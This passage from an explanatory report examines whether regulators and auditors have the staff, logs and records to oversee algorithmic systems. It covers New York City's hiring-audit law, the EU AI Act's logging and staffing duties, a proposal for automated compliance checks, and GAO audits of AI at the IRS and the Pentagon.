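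The same problem limits the comparison between the agency and the Comptroller. All 32 companies had published something, so both teams were checking the quality of existing audits. An official cannot find missing audits by reading the published ones, just as reading the benefit log would not turn up the missing phone call. An official would have to ask employers which tools they use and how much weight they give the scores.

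The Cornell researchers wrote that the law gave the agency no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the agency rarely used it. The text of the law supports the auditors' reading, since it lets the city go to court over violations without requiring a complaint first.

Nearly all of the 386 impact ratios in the reports the Cornell team collected were above 0.8. This may reflect which audits employers publish more than the tools themselves. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the Cornell search began. Employers have a reason to withhold low ratios, because these could help someone sue for discrimination, and the fine for not publishing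 may look cheaper than a lawsuit.

### What a reader can check in a published audit

Gerchick and colleagues collected every bias audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding the documents, copying out the figures and checking them. Officials can use the results as a list of things to look for.

| Check | Knowledge it needs | What the researchers found |
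|---|---|---|
| Is there a date on which the employer began using the tool? | The required contents of a summary | They could not identify one in 86% of audits |
| Did the data come from real applicants? | The difference between historical data and test data | 16% of reports used test data, and the source was unclear in another 9% |
| Does each selection rate equal the number selected divided by the number who applied? | Division | Some did not |
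| Is any impact ratio above 1? | The definition of the ratio | 54% of audits had at least one |
| Is anyone's sex or race unknown? | The effect of missing data on the ratio | 83% of audits were missing it for some applicants |
| Has the employer renewed the audit? | The dates of both audits | They found a 2024 successor for 13 of 25 reports from 2023 |

Some of these findings have innocent explanations. An employer that stopped using its tool does not need a new audit. A ratio above 1 should be impossible, because each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate, but auditors disagreed about which groups to include when choosing the highest. The rules let them leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

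The rules permit test data when there are too few real applicants for a meaningful test. Audits that use it need a closer look because the agency sets no standard for how to create it. One audit used scores from a random number generator. Random scores are the same across groups on average, so such an audit will tend to show little bias however the real tool behaves.

Missing data can greatly change an audit's result. Suppose that in the example with 100 men and 100 women, 20 more people applied without stating their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, 40 of 120 women advanced and the impact ratio is 0.67. If it selected all 20, the ratio is 1. The true ratio behind a published 0.8 could therefore be anywhere in that range. When the researchers applied this method to the real audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where everyone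 with missing data belonged to one group. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that these applicants resembled the others.

Even without that adjustment, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the Cornell figure because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%. A low ratio for a small group may also be due to chance. In the city's sample audit, 7 of 17 Native American women advanced, for a ratio of 0.79. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90.

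That sample audit of an imaginary tool, which the agency printed in its rules, contains a mistake that anyone can find by adding up the numbers. In the table by race, 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants advanced. In the table by race and sex, 90 of 205 Hispanic men and 82 of 190 Hispanic women advanced, a total of 172 out of 395. The other 13 applicants might not have stated their sex, but they cannot account for 32 extra selections. All the other groups add up exactly. The second table gives a ratio of 0.84 for Hispanic applicants instead of the printed 0.97.

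Reviewers cannot answer other questions from the published summary alone. They need contracts to judge whether an auditor is independent, because the rules exclude anyone who helped develop the tool or has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. Employers that use the same tool may also pool their data, so the figures may come mostly from other companies. Gerchick's team found identical results in reports posted by different employers, and often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

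### New posts in the city government

The agency now has more people who could do this work. Mayuga's successor, Sam Levine, announced a research and analytics division in September with 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, according to *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a late-November briefing from the law firm WilmerHale. Mayor Zohran Mamdani also plans to add 71 posts to the agency's staff of 450.

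The agency's staff will have to divide their attention between hiring tools, pricing, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay. In September the agency announced a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash, and penalties for a year of illegal use of one hiring tool would be a tiny fraction of that. The agency has also proposed that companies keep logs of customers' conversations with AI chatbots for three years, which would give its staff another kind of record to read.

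The Comptroller has found similar gaps in how the city oversees its own AI. In a 2023 audit of a sample of agencies, including the police and the education department, his office criticised "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". In a 2026 follow-up, it found that the city had only partly carried out the recommendations by April. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), republished from the local politics magazine City & State (2026), reports that the city had started a process for assessing risks and set up a steering committee. The city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, no consistent standards across agencies and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. Agencies report their own tools, and some of the risk assessments are voluntary.

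The city's technology office replied that its annual report in March had listed a record number of algorithmic tools. Agencies could be using more tools or reporting more of the ones they use, and nobody can tell which without a complete inventory.

Laws the City Council passed in 2025 require a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to examine the tools that city agencies use, evaluate their risks and create a process for complaints. The office was due by June 2026. City Hall told City & State that summer that the work was moving ahead and that the budget included six positions, but by the end of August it had announced nothing more about the office's work or plans.

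## The EU AI Act: logging duties and the staff to enforce them

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires every member state to give its regulators enough expert staff. New York's consumer agency, by contrast, had to enforce a law on hiring algorithms with no new money and, by its own account, no expertise in AI. The Act also requires *providers*, the companies or public bodies that develop high-risk AI systems, to build automatic logging into them. *Deployers*, the organisations that use the systems, must put trained people in charge of them. In July 2026 EU legislators postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, so no regulator has enforced the logging rules yet.

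The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring and some systems that control access to essential public services as high-risk uses. A benefits department in the EU that scored claims with a risk model, like the one in the constructed case, would generally be a deployer of a high-risk system. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. This probably excludes rule-based software such as Horizon and Robodebt, which would put both outside an AI regulator's authority, however well staffed it was.

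### From the log to the regulator

| Article | Duty | Who has it | Start date for stand-alone systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Support the AI literacy of staff | Providers and deployers of any AI system | February 2025, reworded July 2026 |
| 12 | Make the system able to log events automatically | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
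| 19 | Keep the logs for at least six months | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Keep the logs for at least six months; assign trained overseers | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| 70 | Give regulators enough expert staff and report on it | Member states | August 2025 |
| 74 | Give regulators access to documents, data and sometimes source code | Provider | August 2026 |

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a system to record events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, follow the system after its sale and monitor its daily operation. The article lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a watch list. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. Because the article lists no fields for a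 benefit system, the six-entry log in the constructed case would probably comply, but so might one that left out how long caseworker K had the file open.

Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Deployers have the same duty for the logs they control, but if a supplier hosts the system, the department may control very few logs. A reviewer who opened a refused claim six months after the decision, as in this report's first example, could find that the logs had just been deleted.

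Staff also have to be able to find the logs. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover their AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the records. This is a practitioner's judgment rather than a survey finding, but the same could easily be true of a small public body.

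The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between providers and deployers. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply a system whose overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also allow them to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the split of responsibility for automation bias as asymmetric. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer's managers decide how many files a caseworker has to clear in a day, which probably matters at least as much.

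Neither article says how long the training should be, what it should contain or how anyone should test it. Article 26 also requires overseers to have authority, so training alone is not enough. It would not have helped Helen Rose at the Post Office, who had worked out what the Lepton logs showed but couldn't get the data extracts changed. If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the regulator and suspend its use, so the overseer needs a quick route to whoever can order that. IAPP suggests that a deployer should be able to show a named reviewer, that person's power to decide, what triggers an intervention, whom the reviewer escalates to, and a record of what happened.

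*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that ordinary system logs cannot show compliance where people and AI work together. These logs record inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions, but they do not reveal that two people each thought the other was checking, or that an overseer never actually exercised oversight. The paper proposes also keeping a minimum record of the interaction. In the constructed case, such a record might have shown whether K read the file or only clicked.

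Public authorities have an extra duty to register their use of high-risk systems, and they may not use a system that is missing from the EU database. The auditors who examined New York City's own AI tools had no complete list of them to start from.

A regulator will often be the first outsider to examine a public body's system. Independent bodies assess certain products and some biometric systems before they go on sale, but providers of benefit or hiring systems assess their own. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, national regulators get full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train and test the system, where their work requires it. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted tests based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient.

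The researchers who found the wrongly applied income cap in French family benefits by reading the code might have failed that second condition. A regulator in their position would have tests that showed no errors and no obvious reason to call them insufficient. It could point out that its test cases had left out families in the overseas territories, but only if someone on its staff knew the benefit law well enough to notice.

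### A weaker duty to train

Article 4 has applied to every provider and deployer of AI since February 2025, whatever the risk. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" and added that nobody has to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Providers and deployers must still consider their staff's knowledge and experience, the setting in which they will use the system, and the people it will affect.

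The legislators reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and added costs, particularly for small firms. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European AI Board, which has a representative from each member state, must recommend common objectives.

A department that does nothing for its staff still breaches Article 4, so the law firm Cooley goes too far in describing the duty as having shifted from employers to the Commission and member states. But an inspector could previously have asked whether the staff knew enough, and can now ask only what the department has done to help them learn, so a department that showed everyone the same one-hour video would be harder to fault.

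Article 26's stricter wording on people who oversee high-risk systems is unchanged, but it does not apply yet. Until it does, an EU caseworker who approves suspensions proposed by a risk model and wants training can rely only on the Act's weaker duty.

### The new dates

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for benefits, hiring and policing, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates.

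According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system that was on the market before December 2027 falls under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. Cooley's table presents the 2030 deadline as new, but it was already in the 2024 Act.

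The amendment increased the number of systems that can use the 2030 deadline. Under the original timetable, a benefits department that started using a new risk model in November 2027 would have needed compliant logs and trained overseers from the first day. Now it has until August 2030. The legislators also decided to date each system from when the first unit of its type and model reached the market. A supplier that sells one copy before the deadline can therefore keep selling the same design to other departments on the old terms, although those departments must also comply by 2030.

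### Two kinds of regulator

Most of the published staffing figures concern the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit with these powers at 36 people. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a Commission official who counted 145 staff in the whole office, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that has pressed the Commission to use its powers, told Soares that about 35 people worked on enforcement. The figures probably differ because people counted different teams.

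The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the 2027 EU budget. The amending law requires "adequate resources" for the office but does not change the budget process, so it does not guarantee the funding.

Reading a benefits department's logs is normally the job of a national market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems once they are in use, rather than of the AI Office's staff. Both regulators can be involved in one case, however, because the amending law made the AI Office solely responsible for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If a department buys an AI assistant for caseworkers from the company that also made the underlying model, the AI Office generally supervises the company and the national authority supervises the department. The company and the department may each hold part of the logs, so an investigator may have to work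 with both regulators to reconstruct a decision. A national authority can ask the AI Office to look into such a company, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

*Article 70* of the EU AI Act requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. Few people know all of that, so each authority needs a team, and a small country needs the same range of knowledge as a large one. National authorities can ask a panel of independent experts for advice, possibly for a fee.

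Member states must review these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether the authorities have enough money and people. The first reports were due on 2 August 2025. The Commission passes them to the European AI Board, but Article 70 does not require anyone to publish them, and headcounts for the national authorities' AI work are hard to find.

Member states had to name their authorities under the Act by 2 August 2025, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reported that the Commission's list of national contact points had only eight of the required 27 entries in March 2026. A country missing from the list may still have a regulator, but a citizen or a foreign authority would not know whom to call.

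The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), which regulates Germany's energy, telecoms and rail networks, became the country's market surveillance authority and complaints office for the Act on 29 July 2026, almost a year late. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the draft German law concentrated the work in that agency partly to cope with a shortage of qualified staff. According to Dataconomy's *Germany unprepared as EU AI Act enters enforcement phase* (2025), Hamburg's data protection authority had begun training its staff for complex AI tests a year before the Bundesnetzagentur took on these roles, and before any German law gave the Hamburg authority a role. Whether anyone will use those skills on public bodies' systems depends on how the two authorities share the work.

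The new market surveillance authorities will also handle requests from equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights. Under the amended Article 77, these bodies can obtain documents about a high-risk system through the authority, which must get them from the provider or deployer if necessary. These bodies can still use any powers they have under other laws to approach the provider or deployer directly. For a small authority, forwarding documents could take up much of the time it needs for inspections.

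### Turning the Act into automatic checks

With so few inspectors, software could do some of the checking. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) propose 43 automatic checks based mainly on Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. Some run before a new version of the system goes live, some determine whether it may go live, and others run while people are using it. The checks were designed for generative AI, which produces text or images, and for an August 2026 deadline that no longer applies.

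Each check passes or fails and writes a record that names the article and paragraph it concerns. An assessor looking into human oversight can search the evidence for Article 14 instead of reading thousands of log entries. Seven of the checks test the logs themselves, for instance whether they are tamper-evident, complete in form and kept for long enough. Like the fingerprints in the benefit log, these checks cannot detect a phone call that nobody entered. Paul and Nandy also leave for later work the question of how detailed the logs must be when a system can answer the same question in different ways.

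The Act often uses words where a program needs a number. Article 15, for example, asks for "appropriate" robustness, which includes how well a system resists attempts to trick it. Paul and Nandy calculate the required pass rate as

*required rate = max(floor, claimed rate − permitted drop)*

The floor comes from a published benchmark or standard, and the claimed rate from the provider's documentation. If the floor is 90% and the permitted drop is 3 points, a system claimed to withstand 95% of attacks must withstand 92%. If the provider claims only 91%, the system must withstand 90%, because subtracting 3 points gives 88%, which is below the floor. A lower claim therefore reduces the requirement, but never below the floor, so the choice of floor matters most. The software records all three numbers and their sources so that a regulator can challenge them, but the regulator needs someone who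 can tell whether a 90% floor is reasonable.

The oversight checks sort a system's actions into three groups. A person must approve irreversible actions beforehand. Reversible actions with moderate risk go ahead and join a queue for review by a deadline, and reviewers see only a sample of the rest. Another check monitors whether there are enough reviewers to handle the queue, though the paper does not show code for it. Suppose five reviewers each spend six hours a day on reviews and need ten minutes per case. They can review 180 cases a day, so if 240 arrive, the backlog grows by 60 a day and reaches 1,200 after 20 working days, which is almost seven days' work. If managers insist that nothing waits, the average review has to fall to seven and a half minutes. Such a check could have warned K's department before the nine-second approvals, provided that someone entered an honest figure for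 how long a review takes.

Paul and Nandy tried the checks on two company systems and compared the results with a manual audit by legal and engineering experts. Neither system belonged to a public body.

| System | Daily volume | Problems in the manual audit | Problems the checks also found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory chatbot, high-risk | 12,000 questions | 8 | 8 |
| Marketing text generator, limited risk | 3,500 items | 4 | 4 |

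Auditing the chatbot took 72 hours by hand and 18 with the software. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing failures the software had flagged, so it mostly saved them the work of collecting evidence.

Some of the problems would be hard to notice in an occasional inspection. The chatbot's team rebuilt its library of reference documents every week, and over six weeks its rate of invented answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The model had not changed, so the rebuilds would probably not have counted as the "substantial modification" that triggers a new assessment under the Act. The software detected the first rebuild by comparing the library's fingerprint with the one from the last assessment. It also found that the system did not log a setting that controls how much its answers vary, so if two people got contradictory advice, an auditor could not tell why.

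The results are promising but limited. The software matched the 12 known problems, but the paper does not report how many false alarms it raised, and the test does not show how it would do on a system that no expert had audited. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that two systems is a small sample and that the "failures" depend on their own reading of the Act.

One of their findings shows why a person has to examine the reason for a pass or fail. The chatbot's team reviewed 50 of its 12,000 daily answers, and the software flagged this as far too few to detect a 5% drop in quality with 95% confidence. By the formula used for the benefit log, if 5% of answers were bad, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one, and 50 falls only slightly short. Estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points would take about 385. The paper does not report the sampling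 rate the software required. Someone has to decide which question the sample should answer before the result can be interpreted.

People also have to decide whether a system is high-risk, whether the contracts with suppliers are adequate, and whether the organisation has met its duties on quality management and registration. Paul and Nandy leave these decisions out of the software, and they warn that a pass covers only the criteria written into the test. For example, Robodebt would have passed an automated test against its own business rules.

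### Time gained or time lost

According to Cooley, the main case for the delay is that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready. The extra 16 months should let the standards bodies finish them and give companies time to prepare. The amending law also cites delays in setting up national authorities. If the rules had started on the original date, Germany's regulator would have had four days to get ready and would have had to train inspectors to apply standards that did not exist.

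The argument against the delay is that public bodies can keep buying and running systems without the Act's logging and oversight, in some cases until 2030. Someone who loses a benefit in 2028 because of an older model may find that nobody recorded the events needed to challenge the decision, and later rules cannot recover those records. The delay may also make it easier for finance ministries to put off paying for inspectors to enforce rules that do not apply yet.

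The argument for more time is convincing on standards but weaker on staff. Governments had a year after the Act entered into force to name their authorities, which requires no technical standard, yet most missed the deadline. Their next staffing reports are due on 2 August 2027, four months before the first high-risk rules apply. That is very little time to hire and train an inspector, so a government that wants to be ready will have to start filling gaps well before it writes the report.

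## US federal agencies: AI oversight after staff losses

While EU governments were looking for AI inspectors, US federal agencies were losing staff who understood their AI systems. In 2025 the Trump administration cut the civilian workforce through dismissals, paid resignations and a hiring freeze. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined AI at the tax agency and the Pentagon, as well as how federal agencies buy AI. Like Britain's audit office, GAO can recommend changes but cannot order them.

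### The tax agency

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March report on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), counted 126 active AI uses in the agency's June 2025 inventory, compared with the 10 the IRS reported in August 2022. Many of the tools help choose tax returns to audit or flag possible fraud. Most of these produce a risk score or a recommendation, and an official decides what to do, much as caseworker K does in the constructed benefit case.

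Four teams that built, bought or checked these tools shrank sharply in the first half of 2025.

| Team | Loss | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Research unit | 63 people who worked on AI full or part time, about a tenth of the unit | Less capacity to build and support AI across the agency |
| AI governance team | Over three-quarters of its staff, including contractors | It stopped checking the quality of inventory entries |
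| Technology chief's AI team | Half its staff and two support contracts | It paused or dropped support for 10 of its 11 AI uses |
| Procurement office | Over 40% of its staff | Officials expected delays to contracts, which about 80% of the AI uses involve |

The losses in the first two rows probably overlap, because the governance team belongs to the research unit. The 10 paused projects were the technology chief's own and were not among the IRS's 126. By February 2026 the IRS had disbanded that team and spread its resources across the IT division.

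The IRS planned to use more AI but had not worked out which skills it needed or how to get them. A human resources official told GAO that the Treasury and the IRS had to finish their strategic plans first. The hiring freeze also prevented the IRS from using its special authority to recruit data scientists quickly, so it was relying on training its remaining staff.

GAO thought training could close some gaps but not all. It distinguishes a staffing gap, where an agency has too few people, from a competency gap, where its people lack the skills. A course can teach analysts to check a model, but they still need time to do it.

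### An incomplete list

GAO found at least one fault in each of 62 inventory entries. More than a quarter of the active uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth of all entries lacked the tool's status or stage of development. The governance team began reviewing entries in 2024 but suspended the reviews in early 2025 for lack of staff. It then accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, because it considered a partial entry better than none.

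Some tools were not listed at all. In an earlier audit of identity checks, GAO had found that the contractor ID.me used AI, including biometric technology, to verify taxpayers. IRS officials said they had not known this. The criminal investigators also had several unlisted AI tools for gathering online information. Officials responsible for unlisted tools knew about the agency's AI rules but did not realise that the rules covered contractors' software.

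A short briefing can correct that misunderstanding. Finding the remaining tools takes more work, because contracts often describe the result an agency wants without mentioning AI. The IRS had bought software that could search the full text of its contracts, and had listed that software in the AI inventory. But in May 2025 its procurement officials had no plans to review existing contracts for AI.

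Staff losses do not explain all of the delays in adding tools to the inventory. Work on one tool for spotting possible insider threats started in November 2022, but the tool was not listed until June 2025, and most of that delay came before the 2025 cuts. Officials attributed some late entries to changing requirements about which technologies to list and to the time it took to tell staff about those requirements.

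The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, which include a skills plan, quality checks and a search of existing contracts. In February 2026 it published a new policy that explains when the rules cover contractors' AI. The policy also restored the central expert reviews that the agency had suspended in March 2025 for AI with significant effects on people's rights or safety. GAO's web page for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still lists all eight as open, pending a letter due from the IRS this autumn.

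### When the records and the experts are both missing

The IRS audits a sample of tax returns for research, partly to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. It first tried using AI to choose returns in the 2019 filing season. According to FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models*, the IRS picked 4,000 returns with the new method and 4,000 with the old one. The next year it used AI to choose the whole sample of about 1,500.

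GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reported that the IRS had not finished documenting these models. The missing items included the options its developers had considered, how they had set risk levels and divided the data, and how to validate an updated model. FedScoop adds that the agency had not clearly recorded who was responsible for each step.

Developers usually train a model on some past tax returns and test it on others they have held back. A successor who doesn't know which returns were held back may test the model on ones it was trained on, which will make the results look better than they should. The successor could divide the data again and train a new model, but that would not explain why the old one picked a particular taxpayer.

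Staff can learn how an AI system works by asking its original developers or, once they have left, by reading good records. An agency gets into trouble when it has neither, and how often that happens depends on whether poor records and staff losses affect the same systems. Suppose an agency has 100 AI systems, of which 30 have poor records and 40 have lost everyone who understood them. If the problems are unrelated, about 12 systems will have both. If they tend to occur together, it could be as many as 30.

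There is reason to expect an overlap at the IRS, because some of the people who left had kept the records. The remaining staff struggled to find out whether particular projects were active, paused or cancelled. When the Treasury and the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, asked the research unit to justify individual contracts, officials found some questions hard to answer because the procurement staff who knew the technical details had left.

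The 2024 audit may have limited the damage to the models for research audits. The IRS finalised their technical documentation in January 2025, just as the departures began, and had documented the choice of models and the risk levels by August, so GAO has closed three of its recommendations on documentation. But in May 2025 officials said they had paused work on a process for validating the models because of "competing priorities". They did not cite the staff losses, although the timing makes a connection plausible.

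An agency can also put a model to new uses before it updates its records. The IRS built one to select returns for research audits, and two other business units now use it to choose taxpayers they suspect of underpaying. All three uses shared one inventory entry. GAO wanted separate entries because each use affects different taxpayers and may carry different risks. IRS officials disagreed, saying the uses had a similar goal. A reviewer relying on that entry could easily check only how the model is used for research audits and overlook the taxpayers it now exposes to ordinary audits.

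### The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division

The Pentagon calls its approach to safe, lawful and trustworthy AI "Responsible AI". Under a 2022 plan, a central office writes the guidance, and the military services and defence agencies carry it out. The department counted 378 AI uses in February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report with the same main title as the one on the IRS.

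Military Times reports that the central office's Responsible AI Division had then filled three of its 10 authorised posts. In April, 29 of the 64 actions in the plan were still incomplete. The working council, where officials from across the department discuss Responsible AI, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The division's officials said other work, including guidance on generative AI, had kept them from organising meetings.

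Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap. ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal contracting, cites differing interpretations of the guidance as an example of what the council should resolve. The council still has no charter setting out its members' duties or how often they must meet.

Three of the division's 10 posts were filled, but the seven vacancies were not necessarily departures, because the division received authority for the posts in 2023 and may never have filled them all. DefenseScoop reported a noticeable number of key departures from the wider AI office in early 2025. The count of three also excludes staff elsewhere in the department. Each service or agency was supposed to name or hire its own lead for Responsible AI, and officials said this was one of the first actions they completed. But six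 of the 10 parts of the department that GAO surveyed said that sharing tools and good practice would help them, so local leads had not made the central team unnecessary.

GAO also asked officials about 10 AI projects, including tools for identifying targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a story by the broadcaster NPR, gives their answers:

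- Six said their teams had identified risks in using the tool in operations.
- Four said its requirements did not align with the Responsible AI principles.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor it continuously after deployment.

Ten projects out of 378 are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The third answer is still worrying because monitoring a system after deployment requires logs, and developers have to decide what it will record before it goes into use.

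The Pentagon agreed to write a charter and address the division's staffing. It had done neither by 22 October and did not tell NPR when it would. Officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured. The office had previously reported to the deputy defence secretary but had been moved under the research and engineering chief.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The department's 2022 plan makes nearly the opposite case, that responsible practices build trust and so help troops adopt AI sooner. GAO used the plan's reasoning in its recommendations, which may have made them easier for the department to accept.

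Agencies have not always acted on recommendations they accepted. In December 2023 GAO recommended that the Pentagon fully define and identify its AI workforce and set a timeline for doing so. The department partly agreed to the timeline, planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 and said it needed more money. GAO has now asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on earlier recommendations, including those on the workforce. The department can't tell which of its AI workers need training until it knows who they are.

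### Buying AI without a record of past purchases

Vendors know far more about their products than the officials who buy them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examines how agencies handle this. FedScoop's *Agencies fall short on documenting AI acquisition best practices, GAO says* reports that the auditors analysed 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025. Agencies had trouble getting access to subject matter experts, protecting government data and judging costs. Without such an expert, a contracting officer must rely mostly on the vendor's own description to decide whether a proposed tool would work.

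The White House budget office had told agencies to share what they learned from buying AI through an online collection run by the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing. Officials at the GSA and the defence, homeland security and veterans departments said they were not ready to contribute, because their policies did not require them to collect these lessons. Officials at all four agencies said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own. They wanted examples from other buyers and contract terms that their agencies had already vetted.

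Contract terms affect what an auditor can see years later. Under its contract with Fujitsu, the Post Office could request only a limited number of audit extracts without paying extra. A federal buyer who forgets to ask for access to logs or the right to test the system may leave an auditor with the same problem. An official who has run into this could help many others avoid it, but only if someone writes the lesson down.

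All four agencies agreed to change their policies, according to CDO Magazine. The collection would be a cheap supplement to expert advice but could not replace it. A model clause can require a vendor to hand over its test results, but someone at the agency still has to understand them.

### Looking for the harm

GAO can compare filled posts with authorised ones, completed actions with a plan, and inventory entries with the rules. These comparisons are hard to dispute, and the agencies mostly accepted them. They can also prevent problems. In late 2024, GAO noticed wrong deployment dates in the inventory the IRS was using to schedule reviews before a federal deadline, and the IRS corrected them in time.

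None of the three 2026 audits links a wrong tax audit or a battlefield error to a vacant job. The IRS's basic services also did not visibly decline at first, and GAO's *2025 Tax Filing* (2026) found the agency's performance that season similar to earlier years. The IRS took 16 days to process a paper return, down from 20 the year before but above its goal of 13. The auditors still warned of severe risks to future operations.

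Processing times are weak evidence of whether a model picks the right taxpayers to audit. To show that the staff cuts caused harm, an auditor would need cases in which the model wrongly selected someone, and evidence that the checks the IRS stopped would have caught the mistake. Getting that evidence could require rerunning the model, which takes records that the 2024 audit found incomplete, so poor documentation also makes harm hard to prove.

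The IRS could provide a partial answer with figures it already plans to collect. Its 2024 plan for evaluating the research audits includes counting those that end with no change to the tax due and comparing that number with the model's prediction. If audits increasingly ended without any change after the staff losses, that would be a warning sign, though changes in tax law or taxpayers' behaviour could also be the cause.

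The Pentagon also approved about 53,200 resignations in 2025 under the government's paid departure scheme and hired roughly 59,500 fewer civilians than in recent years, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Officials told GAO that the effects were difficult to evaluate. They reported both early benefits from reorganisation and strained capacity, so it would be wrong to assume that every departure weakened oversight.

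### GAO's own capacity

GAO published its AI accountability framework in 2021 after consulting experts from government, industry and nonprofits (Martin, 2021, *GAO Develops Framework to Guide AI Accountability*). The framework covers governance, data, performance and monitoring, and *GAO Offers Framework for Responsible AI Use at VA* (Petersen, 2025) describes its use in testimony to Congress. According to FedScoop's account of the 2024 tax audit, agencies should document what a system is for, what it is not for, how they designed it and what its limits are.

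Auditors used 11 of the framework's practices to check an AI tool for detecting personal information at the Department of Homeland Security. The department had fully implemented four and partly implemented five, according to OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity*. It had not documented where the tool's development data came from or assessed whether the data were reliable. An auditor can find these gaps through documents and interviews, without reading code, but would need to test the tool to learn how often it misses personal information.

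Auditors must also keep up with changing rules. FedScoop's *AI requirements are racking up across government, GAO says* reports that in July 2025 federal agencies faced 94 AI requirements, and 10 bodies had a role in overseeing or advising on government AI. The IRS issued three AI policies between May 2024 and February 2026, so an auditor reviewing a decision made in that period must first find out which one applied.

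In April 2025, Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, told senators that the agency had tripled the number of staff working on AI and issued more than 50 reports about it (MeriTalk's *GAO Chief Dishes on Fed AI Data, Tracks DOGE Data Footprint*). At the same hearing, he asked for a 15% budget increase, partly to restore depleted staffing. In August 2026, GAO made "an AI-ready workforce" one of the five pillars of its strategy for its own use of AI (GAO, 2026).

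GAO's plan for 2027 to 2032 calls for faster hiring in AI, data science and cybersecurity, and for training existing staff in AI skills, according to FedScoop's *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*. The office has lost many people from the IT unit that supports its auditors' systems. Those who left were not necessarily AI auditors, but GAO also has to keep its audit evidence secure and usable. Jennifer Franks, who directs its cybersecurity centre, said that modernisation work had continued and that tight resources had forced the office to set priorities more carefully.

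## National audit offices that audit algorithms

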